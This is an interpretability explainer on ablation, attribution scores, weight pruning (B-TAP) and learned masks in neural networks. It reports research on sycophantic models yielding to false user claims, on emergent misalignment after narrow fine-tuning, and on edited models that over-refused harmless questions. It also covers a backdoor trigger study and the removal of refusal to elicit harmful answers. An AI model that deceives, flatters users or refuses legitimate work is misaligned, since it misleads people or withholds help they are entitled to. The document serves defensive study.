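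If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and the score falls by only 0.2 after the replacement, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in many later heads of several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the score rose after the replacement.

This happens partly because the model rescales the residual stream before computing the scores, dividing it by a number that grows with its length. Removing a head whose output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right token has a score of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5, and removing the head increases the scaling by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, without any change in the output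 of later heads or neurons. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

The choice of replacement affects the size of this rescaling. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. The scaling increased on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with a value from other text, on 99% with the average, and on all of them with zero. They therefore recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling fixed during the experiment.

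Another cause is what they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, they ablated one late head on the tokens where it mattered most, and in over 40% of cases a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. The neurons that did this varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

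Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. More tentatively, they suggested that several layers may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it signals to the others that the job is done. This idea fits the backup heads in GPT-2, but other kinds of head don't seem to have backups.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has one cause. In their account, some later parts of the network always counteract an earlier part, and they do so less when an ablation weakens that part's signal. They are following the same rule as before the ablation, even though they appear to be reacting to the damage.

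To test this, they needed to vary the signal gradually, so they put every replacement value on one scale. Take two matched inputs with opposite answers. If a unit has the value a on the current input and a′ on its partner, replacing its value with v is a dose of

λ = 2 × (midpoint of a and a′ − v) ÷ (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 leaves the unit's value unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two inputs, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Doses below −1 move it past the partner's value.

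Suppose a unit's value is 4 on one input and 2 on its partner. The midpoint is 3, so setting the unit to zero on the first input is a dose of 2 × 3 ÷ (2 − 4) = −3, far beyond anything the two inputs produce. On the partner input, the same zero is a dose of 2 × 3 ÷ (4 − 2) = +3, which exaggerates the partner's own signal instead of weakening it. If the two values are 4 and 0, setting the unit to zero on the first input is a dose of 2 × 2 ÷ (0 − 4) = −1, which is the partner's value.

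Other ablations also give doses that the experimenter did not choose. Replacing a unit's value with its average over a balanced set of inputs gives a dose near 0 for a typical pair. But when the unit has nearly the same value on both inputs, even a slightly different average is a large dose. In the data of Ahmad and colleagues, such doses reached a size of 5.1. A value from a random input of the same task usually gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, if that input has the same answer, or near −1, which swaps the signal, if it doesn't. Each happens about half the time.

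Ahmad and colleagues had four models judge statements as true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the effect on the margin between the right and the wrong verdict. They also used the weights alone to choose a set of later units whose output raises or lowers the scores of words related to truth and falsity. These units, all of which they call "directions", were neurons, single output channels of attention heads, and directions obtained by factoring weight matrices.

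For each dose and each later direction, they made two interventions, one inside the other:

1. They set the core to dose λ on the current statement and recorded the margin.
2. They set the core to the same dose on the partner statement and recorded the later direction's value there.
3. They ran the current statement again, with the core still at dose λ, and patched in the value from step 2.
4. They subtracted the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 1. The result is the direction's contribution at that dose.

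A positive contribution supports the right verdict, and a negative one opposes it. Because steps 1 and 3 use the same dose, the core's own effect on the margin largely cancels out. They then fitted a straight line,

contribution = own + γ·λ

with the same slope γ for true and false statements but a separate constant for each. A negative slope means that the direction opposes the core's signal, and a positive one that it reinforces the signal. They used the doses +1, 0 and −1 for the fit. Afterwards, they ran the doses +0.5 and −0.5 to see whether the lines predicted the results.

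| Model | Core's share of the effect | Directions tested | Opposing | Reinforcing | Variation explained at the new doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 52.7% | 20 | 18 | 0 | 91% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53.9% | 22 | 14 | 3 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.9% | 16 | 9 | 5 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 56.6% | 23 | 11 | 8 | 65% |

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, 52 of them opposing and 16 reinforcing. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. At the new doses, the lines were typically off by 9% of the range over which a direction's contribution varied.

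One neuron in Qwen shows why this can look like repair. Its contribution to the margin is roughly −1.79 − 1.16λ. It lowers the margin by 2.95 in the intact model (λ = 1), by 1.79 with the core at the midpoint (λ = 0), and by 0.63 with the core swapped to the partner's value (λ = −1). The neuron reduces support for the right verdict in all three cases, but a researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would see its contribution rise and might conclude that it was compensating for the ablation.

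These contributions begin to change with the first small reduction, which is the evidence that the opposition exists before any ablation. A backup that switched on only after damage would stay level until the signal had become weak enough, and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the slopes tended to be steeper for directions whose input weights line up with the core's output vector (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). A researcher can calculate this alignment without running the model, but it predicts only which directions have steep slopes, not whether they oppose or reinforce.

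The count of 68 is weaker evidence for a straight line than it seems. A direction was counted if its slope differed from zero, so the count includes a few that a line described poorly. The new doses also lay between the ones used for fitting, where many smooth curves would have given similar predictions. Most responses levelled off beyond −1, so the line doesn't predict the effect of a large dose such as the −3 in the example above.

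The account explains some of the noise Rushing and Nanda reported. If each random replacement gives a different dose, the same slope produces a different amount of apparent repair each time. Ahmad and colleagues also looked at GPT-2 small on the sentences about names, where self-repair was first discovered. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were opposing. But no single cause explains every case. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for heads in the last layer, where no later heads or neurons could counteract them, so the rescaling must have been responsible. In the true-or-false task, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change. The difference may be partly due to the intervention, since swapping one natural value for another doesn't necessarily shorten the stream the way removing a head does.

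The four-model experiment covers one task with two possible answers, read at a single token. The ratio of 52 to 16 also reflects the choice of directions with recognisable words, and other directions might give a different ratio. Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out real backups elsewhere, meaning parts that have almost no link to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

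The formula is useful for planning an ablation on matched inputs, even if the linear law turns out to apply in few cases. It shows in advance how far a replacement will push each pair, and setting the unit to the pair's own midpoint always gives a dose of 0. It also shows that a constant can remove the difference in the unit's value between the two inputs but can't reverse it, because later parts of the network receive the same value on both. To reverse the difference, the researcher has to set the value separately for each input, as in patching.

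### Redundant parts and joint ablation

Removing one of the twin neurons described earlier left the decision unchanged but still lowered the margin. Redundancy can hide even that effect, as in a network with the margin

m = min(1, a + b) − 0.5

At a = b = 1, the margin is 0.5. Removing either unit alone leaves it at min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5. Removing both lowers it to −0.5, a change of −1. Fading both units together also reveals the dependence, because the margin stays at 0.5 until each is at half strength and then falls.

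The direct solution is joint ablation, which removes several parts at once. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, which are few enough to test, but 2^144 (about 2 × 10^43) possible sets. One way to narrow the search is to remove the parts already known to matter, then look for others whose ablation has become more damaging. Ahmad and colleagues describe a 2026 method that finds backups this way.

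The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives each part a single score that takes all combinations of parts into account. If every part is removed and the parts are then added back one at a time, each one changes the result by some amount. A part's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. In the example, if a comes first, it raises the margin from −0.5 to 0.5, and b then adds nothing. If b comes first, b adds 1 and a adds nothing. Each unit therefore gets (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5. The values always add up to the difference between the intact network's result and the result with everything removed, which here is 1.

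Two units can have the same Shapley values for quite different reasons, as these three networks show at a = b = 1.

| Margin | Change from removing one unit | Change from removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) − 0.5 (either is enough) | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5·a + 0.5·b − 0.5 (each adds half) | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| max(0, a + b − 1) − 0.5 (both are necessary) | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

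The score divides credit fairly among the units but does not show how they work together, so it is best to report the single and joint ablations as well.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared the two approaches on a 19-neuron network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network, whose connections they evolved with an algorithm, averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. They ablated each neuron and connection separately, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

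In the single ablations, removing neuron 0 had almost no effect, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. By Shapley value, neuron 0 was the most important neuron, and its importance came from that connection. A connection from one of the inputs to neuron 0, which had seemed irrelevant when removed alone, had a negative Shapley value.

The network's activity showed why. Neuron 0 represents the action of doing nothing. The input pushes it to become active, and its connection to itself holds it back. Without that connection, neuron 0 wins too often and the player stands still. If the input connection is also removed, nothing pushes neuron 0 to become active, and the network plays normally again. Neuroscientists have also seen a second lesion undo the damage from a first in animals and people, and call this a paradoxical lesion effect. Removing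 the whole neuron seemed harmless because it removed both connections at once.

Even 19 neurons have 524,288 possible combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag relied on sampling. To measure how pairs of connections interact, they had to cut the number of orders from 1,000 to 100, which made the estimates less certain. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, 1,000 orders would take about 144,000 ablations, compared with 144 if each head were ablated alone, and each ablation would be tested on the full set of examples. Many of the ablated networks would also be missing most of their heads. Their activations could be far from anything natural, so part of a head's Shapley value may reflect how a badly damaged network behaves. A researcher can limit both problems by using single ablations and gradients to pick a few dozen candidates, then removing only those in combination.

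## Scoring every weight with gradients

To ablate every weight separately, a researcher has to run the model once per weight on every example. If one run through a small set of examples takes a second, testing all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model takes about 250 years. Gradients roughly estimate the effect of ablating each weight, for all the weights at once, so a researcher can pick the most promising ones and ablate only those.

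### The first-order score

The gradient ∂m/∂w is the rate at which the margin m changes as the weight w changes. If w changes by a small amount d, the margin changes by about d·∂m/∂w. Setting w to zero changes it by −w, which gives the estimate

score = −w·∂m/∂w

The score is called first-order because it treats the margin as a straight line in w. A backward pass, the procedure that training uses to compute gradients, finds ∂m/∂w for every weight and takes only about twice as long as a forward pass. In PyTorch, for one prompt and a weight matrix `W`:

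```python
scores = model(**inputs).logits[0, -1]
margin = scores[right] - scores[wrong]
model.zero_grad()
margin.backward()
estimate = -W.detach() * W.grad
```

The gradients need as much memory as the weights, which is another 16 GB for the 8-billion-weight model.

A negative score means removing the weight should lower the margin, so the weight supports the answer. A positive score means the weight works against the answer. The table compares the scores with the true changes in the small network at (1.5, 1).

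| Weight | Value | ∂m/∂w | Score | True change at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| u1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| w2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| u2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four estimates are exact. The estimate for w1 is too large because of the ReLU. As w1 falls from 1, the margin falls three times as fast until w1 reaches 1/3, where neuron a switches off and the margin stops falling. The total drop is 2, but the estimate is 3. The scores therefore rank w1 above u1, although removing either has the same effect.

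In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) used nearly the same score for pruning, which means removing weights to make a network smaller. They multiplied each weight by a switch c, which is 1 if the weight is present and 0 if it is absent. The derivative of the training loss with respect to c, taken at c = 1, is the weight times its gradient. They ignored the sign of this derivative to keep every weight with a large influence in either direction.

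### Scoring a loss or a margin

A margin compares two answers, but many behaviours take a whole paragraph to show. For these, a researcher can score the loss, which is minus the log-probability of a given response. This reverses the meaning of the sign, so a positive −w·∂ℓ/∂w means that removing the weight should make the response less likely. Some papers also leave out the minus sign, so a reader needs to check which end of a ranking contains the weights that support the behaviour, because removing weights from the wrong end can strengthen it.

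The loss is also curved where the margin is linear. With two possible answers, the loss is ln(1 + e^−m), and its gradient is −(1 − p) times the gradient of the margin, where p is the probability of the right answer. At (1.5, 1), p is 73%, so the loss score for u1 is 0.27 × 2 = 0.54. Removing u1 raises the loss by 1.00, from 0.31 to 1.31, which is nearly twice the estimate, although the margin score was exact. On an example with a margin of 6, the factor 1 − p is only 0.0025, so examples on which the model is confident contribute little to an average of loss scores. Like the log-probability, the loss can reflect general damage to the model.

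The gradients of two other quantities give almost no information. KL divergence from the original model can't be negative and is zero before any edit, so it starts at its minimum, where every gradient is zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used measures such as the margin for this reason. A fully trained network is similarly close to a minimum of its own training loss. According to *Prospect Pruning* (2022), classic pruning methods therefore relied on second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes.

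### Averaging over examples

A weight can help on one example and hurt on another. At (1.5, 3), the small network answers B with a margin of 1 over A. Removing u1 raises that margin by 2, but at (1.5, 1) it lowers the margin for the network's answer by 2. The two scores average zero, but their absolute values average 2.

A signed average helps find weights that consistently support a behaviour. Absolute values are better for finding weights that should be left alone, since a large change in either direction could do damage. Absolute values take more computation because they require a separate gradient for each example, while a signed average requires only the gradient of the average loss.

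### When the score is wrong

The score overestimated the effect of removing w1, but it can also miss important weights in flat regions. Suppose the small network had a third neuron, c = ReLU(1 − w3·x1), with w3 = 1 and an output weight of −2. At x1 = 1.5 the neuron outputs 0, so the gradient and score for w3 are both zero. Setting w3 to zero raises the neuron's output to 1, which changes the margin from 1 to −1 and reverses the decision.

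Smooth functions have the same problem where they level off. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a function changes by 0.993, but its gradient at the end point gives an estimate of 0.034. Averaging the gradient over the path helps. For w1, the gradient is 3 while w1 falls from 1 to 1/3, then zero until w1 reaches 0, so the average is 2 and the corrected score is −2, which is exact. But if each weight has its own path, this takes several gradients per weight, which is again too slow for billions of weights.

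Most tests of the approximation concern activations. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient with respect to that activation. When Syed and colleagues compared its estimates with real patches in a small model, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice the true size. Sun and colleagues used the corresponding formula for weights to shortlist which ones to transplant.

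Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that estimates can also fail when a part's direct effect nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the total is 0.2. A 10% error that makes the indirect effect −1.98 shrinks the estimated total to 0.02. To break up the cancellation, they repeat the calculation while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time.

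Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for the five most important components in 14 combinations of model and task, and found that it ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by its estimate. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the way later layers respond, and corrected it with a second-derivative term that takes about one more backward pass. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the correction cut the error in Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 8%. In Pythia-410M it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the patches were too large for it. Splitting each patch into five steps reduced the error to 18%. The correction would not help with w1 in the small network, because the margin is a straight line on either side of the bend and its second derivative there is zero.

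Errors also build up when a researcher removes many weights together, because the method adds their scores without accounting for interactions. The scores for w1 and u1 add up to −5, but removing both lowers the margin by only 2, since removing either one already removes neuron a's contribution. When units are redundant, the scores can instead underestimate the effect. With the margin min(1, a + b) − 0.5 from the previous section, both units score zero at a = b = 1, although removing both changes the margin by −1.

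A part can score high without controlling the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them continue a text in French. In late layers, some features scored high because they helped produce the French words, but intervening on them did not control the backdoor.

The scores can therefore select candidates, but only ablation can test them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes using the two together as normal practice. Kramár and colleagues look for weights the scores missed by patching random groups of the low-scoring parts, and they use the results to put an upper bound on how large a missed effect could be.

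### Separating one behaviour from everything else

The highest-scoring weights for a behaviour often include many that the model needs for everything, such as those that keep its sentences grammatical. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) addressed this with a set difference, selecting the parts that scored high on safety examples but not on ordinary tasks.

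Hadas Orgad and colleagues developed the idea into Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP) in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They wanted to know which weights a model uses to write harmful answers once something has got past its training to refuse. The procedure was:

1. They disabled refusal in a copy of the model and collected its answers to harmful requests. They scored every weight of the original model on 412 of these answers, using the signed average of the loss score.
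2. They scored every weight on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, using absolute values.
3. They took the weights that most supported the harmful answers, left out any that ranked high on the ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

The protected list was much longer than the list of candidates. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the protected list held the top 0.07% of weights, while the candidates were the top 0.004% for harmful answers. The team chose these cutoffs on separate examples to keep harmfulness low while losing little accuracy on trivia questions. The scores worked much better on plain text than on text with the special markers that separate turns in a conversation. The team suspects that the markers raise the scores of weights that handle the format.

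### What happened when they removed the weights

The final sets contained about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model. The team tested three models on new harmful requests, under several conditions designed to get past refusal. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific it was. Harmfulness fell sharply in all three models, while most general abilities changed little. Trivia accuracy, for example, fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

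When the models could still refuse, they mostly went back to refusing; otherwise, they often produced repetitive or incoherent text. In the hardest condition, however, the reduction was far from complete. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the edited 14- and 32-billion-weight Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. By the formula given earlier, the necessity of the removed weights in Llama was 1 − 0.35 ÷ 0.67 = 0.48.

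Orgad and colleagues claim that the selected weights are necessary for writing a harmful answer, but not that they are sufficient. Keeping these weights and zeroing all the others makes the model collapse, because writing a harmful answer also requires the weights that produce language in general.

To see whether different harms depend on the same weights, the team selected weights using one type of harmful request, edited them, and tested the model on another type. They first removed any examples that belonged to both types. Editing the weights chosen from requests for malicious software also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, and nearly every other pair of types gave a similar result. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially, but they included almost none of the weights that scored highest on trivia.

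### Testing whether these particular weights matter

Removing the matched random weights had no effect on general ability either, but that is a weak control, because removing so few random weights from a large model does almost nothing.

A stricter comparison removed the next group in the ranking instead of the top-ranked weights. This also reduced harmfulness, but by less. In Llama the difference was modest, and removing the next group did more damage to instruction following. In the Qwen models, removing the top group worked much better. The ranking is therefore informative, though there is no sharp line between the weights that matter and those just below them.

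The team also tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, by scoring weights on answers to 1,000 trivia questions. In all three models, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy. B-TAP therefore doesn't isolate every behaviour, and it remains unclear whether other abilities can be separated as well as harmful answers can.

The team also tried removing the selected weights from only a range of consecutive layers. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough to match the effect of removing the full set. For harmful answers, it took half the layers in Llama, and even half was not enough in the Qwen models. A model's refusals may therefore depend on a narrow band of layers, unlike its harmful answers.

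### Side effects and recovery

Instruction following declined more than any other general ability, partly because the edited models refused too often. On harmless questions about personal finance, Llama's refusals rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct refused only 1.4% of these questions but began apologising in 73% of its answers. The ordinary instructions used to protect weights had been filtered to exclude safety-related requests, which may be one reason the method did not protect answers to harmless questions on nearby topics.

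The models also refused to explain why a request was harmful. Once the team got past these refusals, Llama's explanations scored 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6 before the edit, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's scored 3.9, down from 5.0. Llama still recognised harmful requests but now called 32% of harmless ones harmful, up from 2%. The edit affected the models' understanding of harm but left much of it intact.

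Fine-tuning the edited models on just 30 harmful examples restored much of their ability to write harmful answers, so the information they needed was still largely present. The recovery was incomplete, and some answers had the format of a harmful reply but no usable content. A second language model rated how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions. After the same fine-tuning, the unedited models had a median rating of 9 out of 10, while the edited ones received many more low ratings.

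### Comparing stages of training

Models trained to refuse harmful requests showed a much clearer separation than models without that training. To see when the separation appeared, Orgad and colleagues applied B-TAP to six successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published its intermediate stages. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness they could achieve while losing at most 10 percentage points of trivia accuracy.

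| Latest stage of training | Refusal left in place | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 47.1% | not tested |
| Further training on selected text | 54.7% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | not tested |
| Imitating example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Learning to prefer better answers (DPO) | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After the model learned to imitate example answers, removing weights mostly made it refuse more, so the effect shrank once the team disabled refusal. After DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, removing weights instead damaged the model's ability to write harmful answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, resembled the imitation stage, with reductions of 90.4% and 39.7%.

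These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best results from many settings, measured on the same examples used to compare those settings. The versions of OLMo also differ in more than safety training, so we can't conclude from the comparison that safety training alone caused the change. Results also varied with size among Qwen models. The team found no separation at 1.5 billion weights, separation with significant drawbacks at 7 billion, and the clearest separation at 14 and 32 billion.

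### Removing weights before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tested whether removing certain weights beforehand would prevent this spread. They used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, with 6,000 examples of each:

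1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it answer the other 1,000 questions.
2. They used those answers to score the weights of the original model, and zeroed the selected weights there.
3. They fine-tuned this edited model on the same 5,000 examples.

The researchers then asked each model eight open-ended questions and counted only answers that were coherent, misaligned and unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning. The edited models gave fewer such answers for every combination of model and subject. The edited models still learned the bad advice as well as unedited models did, even on the 1,000 questions used to choose the weights. The edit therefore limited how far the behaviour spread without preventing the models from learning.

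Removing weights chosen from one kind of advice often reduced the spread from another. Removing random weights had no such effect, and removing the weights for harmful answers helped only occasionally, so the spread and the harmful answers seem to depend largely on different weights. Removal sometimes had side effects. For example, removing the weights chosen from extreme-sports advice noticeably reduced Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's programming ability.

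### A behaviour that B-TAP could not isolate

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad applied B-TAP to a model's tendency to accept a user's false claims. They scored weights on 512 answers in which the model gave in. Because the scale of the scores can differ between matrices, they ranked the weights within each matrix before combining the rankings. They then removed the top 1,000, about one in every ten million weights.

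The edited models gave in less often, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure. They could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt, so the edit had not made them ignore the prompt altogether. But they also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when a reliable source gave them the right one. Neither set of examples used for scoring contained such corrections, so the set difference included no safeguard for them.

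To check whether the two behaviours share weights, the team repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples of users' claims gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the method was fairly consistent, and the one-third overlap means the behaviours share only some of their weights. A researcher who wants to keep a closely related ability has to include examples of it when choosing which weights to protect, and even then the two may not be separable.

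## Learning masks and splitting weight matrices into removable parts

Gradient scores ignore interactions between weights, so they can mislead a researcher who removes thousands of weights together. Training a mask avoids this problem by searching for a whole set of weights at once. A mask assigns each weight a 0 or a 1. Multiplying the weights by the mask removes those assigned a 0 and keeps those assigned a 1.

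### Training a mask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) developed this method in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* to find the weights that carry out one particular function in a trained network. The procedure is:

1. Train the network on its full task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a target task, usually a part of the original training data. For a network that can add and multiply, this could be the additions alone.
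3. Give each weight a number k that sets the probability of keeping it, 1/(1 + e^−k). Every k starts at about 2.2, which gives a probability of 90%.
4. Draw a 0 or a 1 for each weight with these probabilities, and run the network on the target task with the resulting mask.
5. Adjust every k by gradient descent to reduce the loss on the target task plus a penalty, α times the sum of all the k. Repeat steps 4 and 5 thousands of times.
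6. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 50%.

The penalty pushes every k down, so a weight survives only if the target task pushes its k back up.

The mask contains only zeros and ones because fractions would rescale the weights, which could give the network a new function. But a random 0 or 1 has no useful gradient. The solution is to draw a smooth number s between 0 and 1, round it, and use the gradient of s as if the rounding had not happened. In PyTorch:

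```python
u1, u2 = torch.rand(2, *k.shape).clamp(1e-6, 1 - 1e-6)
s = torch.sigmoid(k - torch.log(torch.log(u1) / torch.log(u2)))
b = ((s > 0.5).float() - s).detach() + s
masked_W = W * b
```

`b` is 0 or 1, but it has the same gradient as `s`. Passing `masked_W` to `functional_call` runs the network with this mask.

If α is too small, the mask keeps weights that the task doesn't need, and different tasks seem to share more weights than they do. If α is too large, the mask loses weights the task needs. Csordás and colleagues choose α by training a mask on the full task. They raise α until accuracy starts to fall, then lower it until the network keeps, for example, 95% of its original accuracy. To see how stable the masks were, they trained two masks for each of 100 combinations of network and task. On average, 93% of the weights that were in either mask were in both.

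### Testing the kept weights and the removed ones

Running the network with only the kept weights tests whether they are sufficient for the target task. Inverting the mask, which removes those weights and restores all the others, tests whether they are necessary.

Csordás and colleagues tried both on a network that received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs, but the network could have learned addition once and used it for both. The table shows the accuracy of a feedforward network. Guessing would give 1%.

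| Weights in use | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Kept by the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those | 20% | 94% |
| Kept by the mask for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those | 92% | 21% |

The network had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. The separation was even cleaner in a recurrent network, which scored 2% on a + b and 100% on the other sum when the mask for a + b was inverted.

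To check that the method could also detect shared weights, the team copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other. The hidden layers then received the same numbers for both sums and had to use the same weights. The two masks overlapped almost completely in those layers.

In another test, the team inverted the mask for a + b in the hidden layers only, removing the hidden weights it had selected and leaving every input and output weight in place. The network still got about 90% of both sums right. It seems to have several ways to compute a + b, and the mask isolated one that is sufficient but not necessary.

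Inverted masks are also hard to interpret when two tasks share weights. In a network that could add or multiply, with the same inputs and outputs for both, inverting the addition mask lowered accuracy to 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication. Inverting the multiplication mask, which contained 3.8 times as many weights, lowered both accuracies to about 20%. The unmodified addition mask was more informative, because with only those weights the feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

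### Weights that serve one class of images

The team then looked for weights that an image classifier needs for only one class. They trained one mask on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and another with one class left out. Weights in the first mask but not the second should be those that only the missing class needs. They kept the output layer's mask from the ten-class run so the network could still predict the missing class.

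In a simple network, accuracy fell by 40% to 60% on the class whose weights were removed, while the other classes lost little. In a 110-layer network, the drop for some classes was close to 100%. The errors also showed which classes rely on similar features. Without the weights for airplanes, the network often misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. Removing the weights for cats made it better at recognising dogs, and removing those for dogs made it better at recognising cats.

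However, the removed weights may not serve only one class. The training examples included no airplanes, so "airplane" was always a wrong answer. The mask could therefore reduce the loss by removing weights that favour that answer, even if they also contributed somewhat to recognising other classes.

### When a mask creates the function it seems to find

The small network from the beginning answers A when 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.5) is greater than ReLU(x2). Suppose a researcher trains a mask on a different task, answering A whenever x1 is above 0.5. Removing u2 solves this task perfectly, because the margin is then 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.5). The masked network uses only existing parts, but it computes a function that the intact network doesn't. At (1.5, 3), for example, the intact network answers B.

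With millions of weights to choose from, a mask can make a network perform a task even if nobody has trained the network. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a search through a large image network with random weights. The search found a subset of the weights that matched the accuracy of a smaller trained network on ImageNet, a large and varied image collection. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024), masks that only switched hidden units on or off in a random network reached about 92% accuracy on handwritten digits. If a mask reached 92% on the same digits in a trained network, that would therefore not show that the ability came from training.

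The usual control is to repeat the whole mask search on an untrained network of the same design. Béna and Goodman (2021) did this in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. Their network had two connected halves, each of which received one handwritten digit. They trained masks to recognise one of the digits with 5% of the weights, then counted how many of those weights were in each half. Masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones, so they depended on something that training had produced. *Break It Down* (2023) uses the same control for masks on language tasks, because if masks performed equally well on random models, their performance would not be evidence of what the trained model had learned.

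This control can't rule out the problem in the small network. The mask there relies on neuron a, which training produced, so an untrained network would probably do worse. The mask would then pass the control even though the intact network never performs the task. Choosing a target task that the intact network already does well reduces this risk, and Csordás and colleagues always used part of the original training data.

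They also checked whether masks changed what the remaining weights compute. They masked either the early or the late layers and left the others unmasked. If the masked layers had started to compute something different, the unmasked layers should no longer have worked with them. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a large double-addition network with masked early layers, where the mask may have cut some of the alternative routes in half.

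### Why single weights are often the wrong unit

A mask can only keep or remove whole weights, but a network may use the same weights for several functions. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each input is a multiple of either (1, 1), which carries one kind of information, or (1, −1), which carries another. Zeroing the top left weight changes the output for (1, 1) from (2, 2) to (0, 2), and the output for (1, −1) from (2, −2) to (0, −2). Removing either nonzero weight therefore damages both functions.

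The matrix can also be written as a sum, W = P + Q:

- P has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1)
- Q has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

For the input (1, 1), Q outputs (0, 0), so removing Q leaves the result at (2, 2). For (1, −1), P outputs (0, 0). A researcher can therefore remove the part that handles one kind of input without changing the output for the other kind. Many other pairs of matrices add up to W. P and Q are the useful pair because of the inputs the layer receives, so a method needs data as well as the weights to find them.

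In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that neurons, heads and layers have the same problem as single weights, because one function can be spread over many of them. For example, the knowledge that the sky is blue might be a single mechanism that involves several neurons in different layers. They propose attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits all of a network's weights into components. The components should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible.

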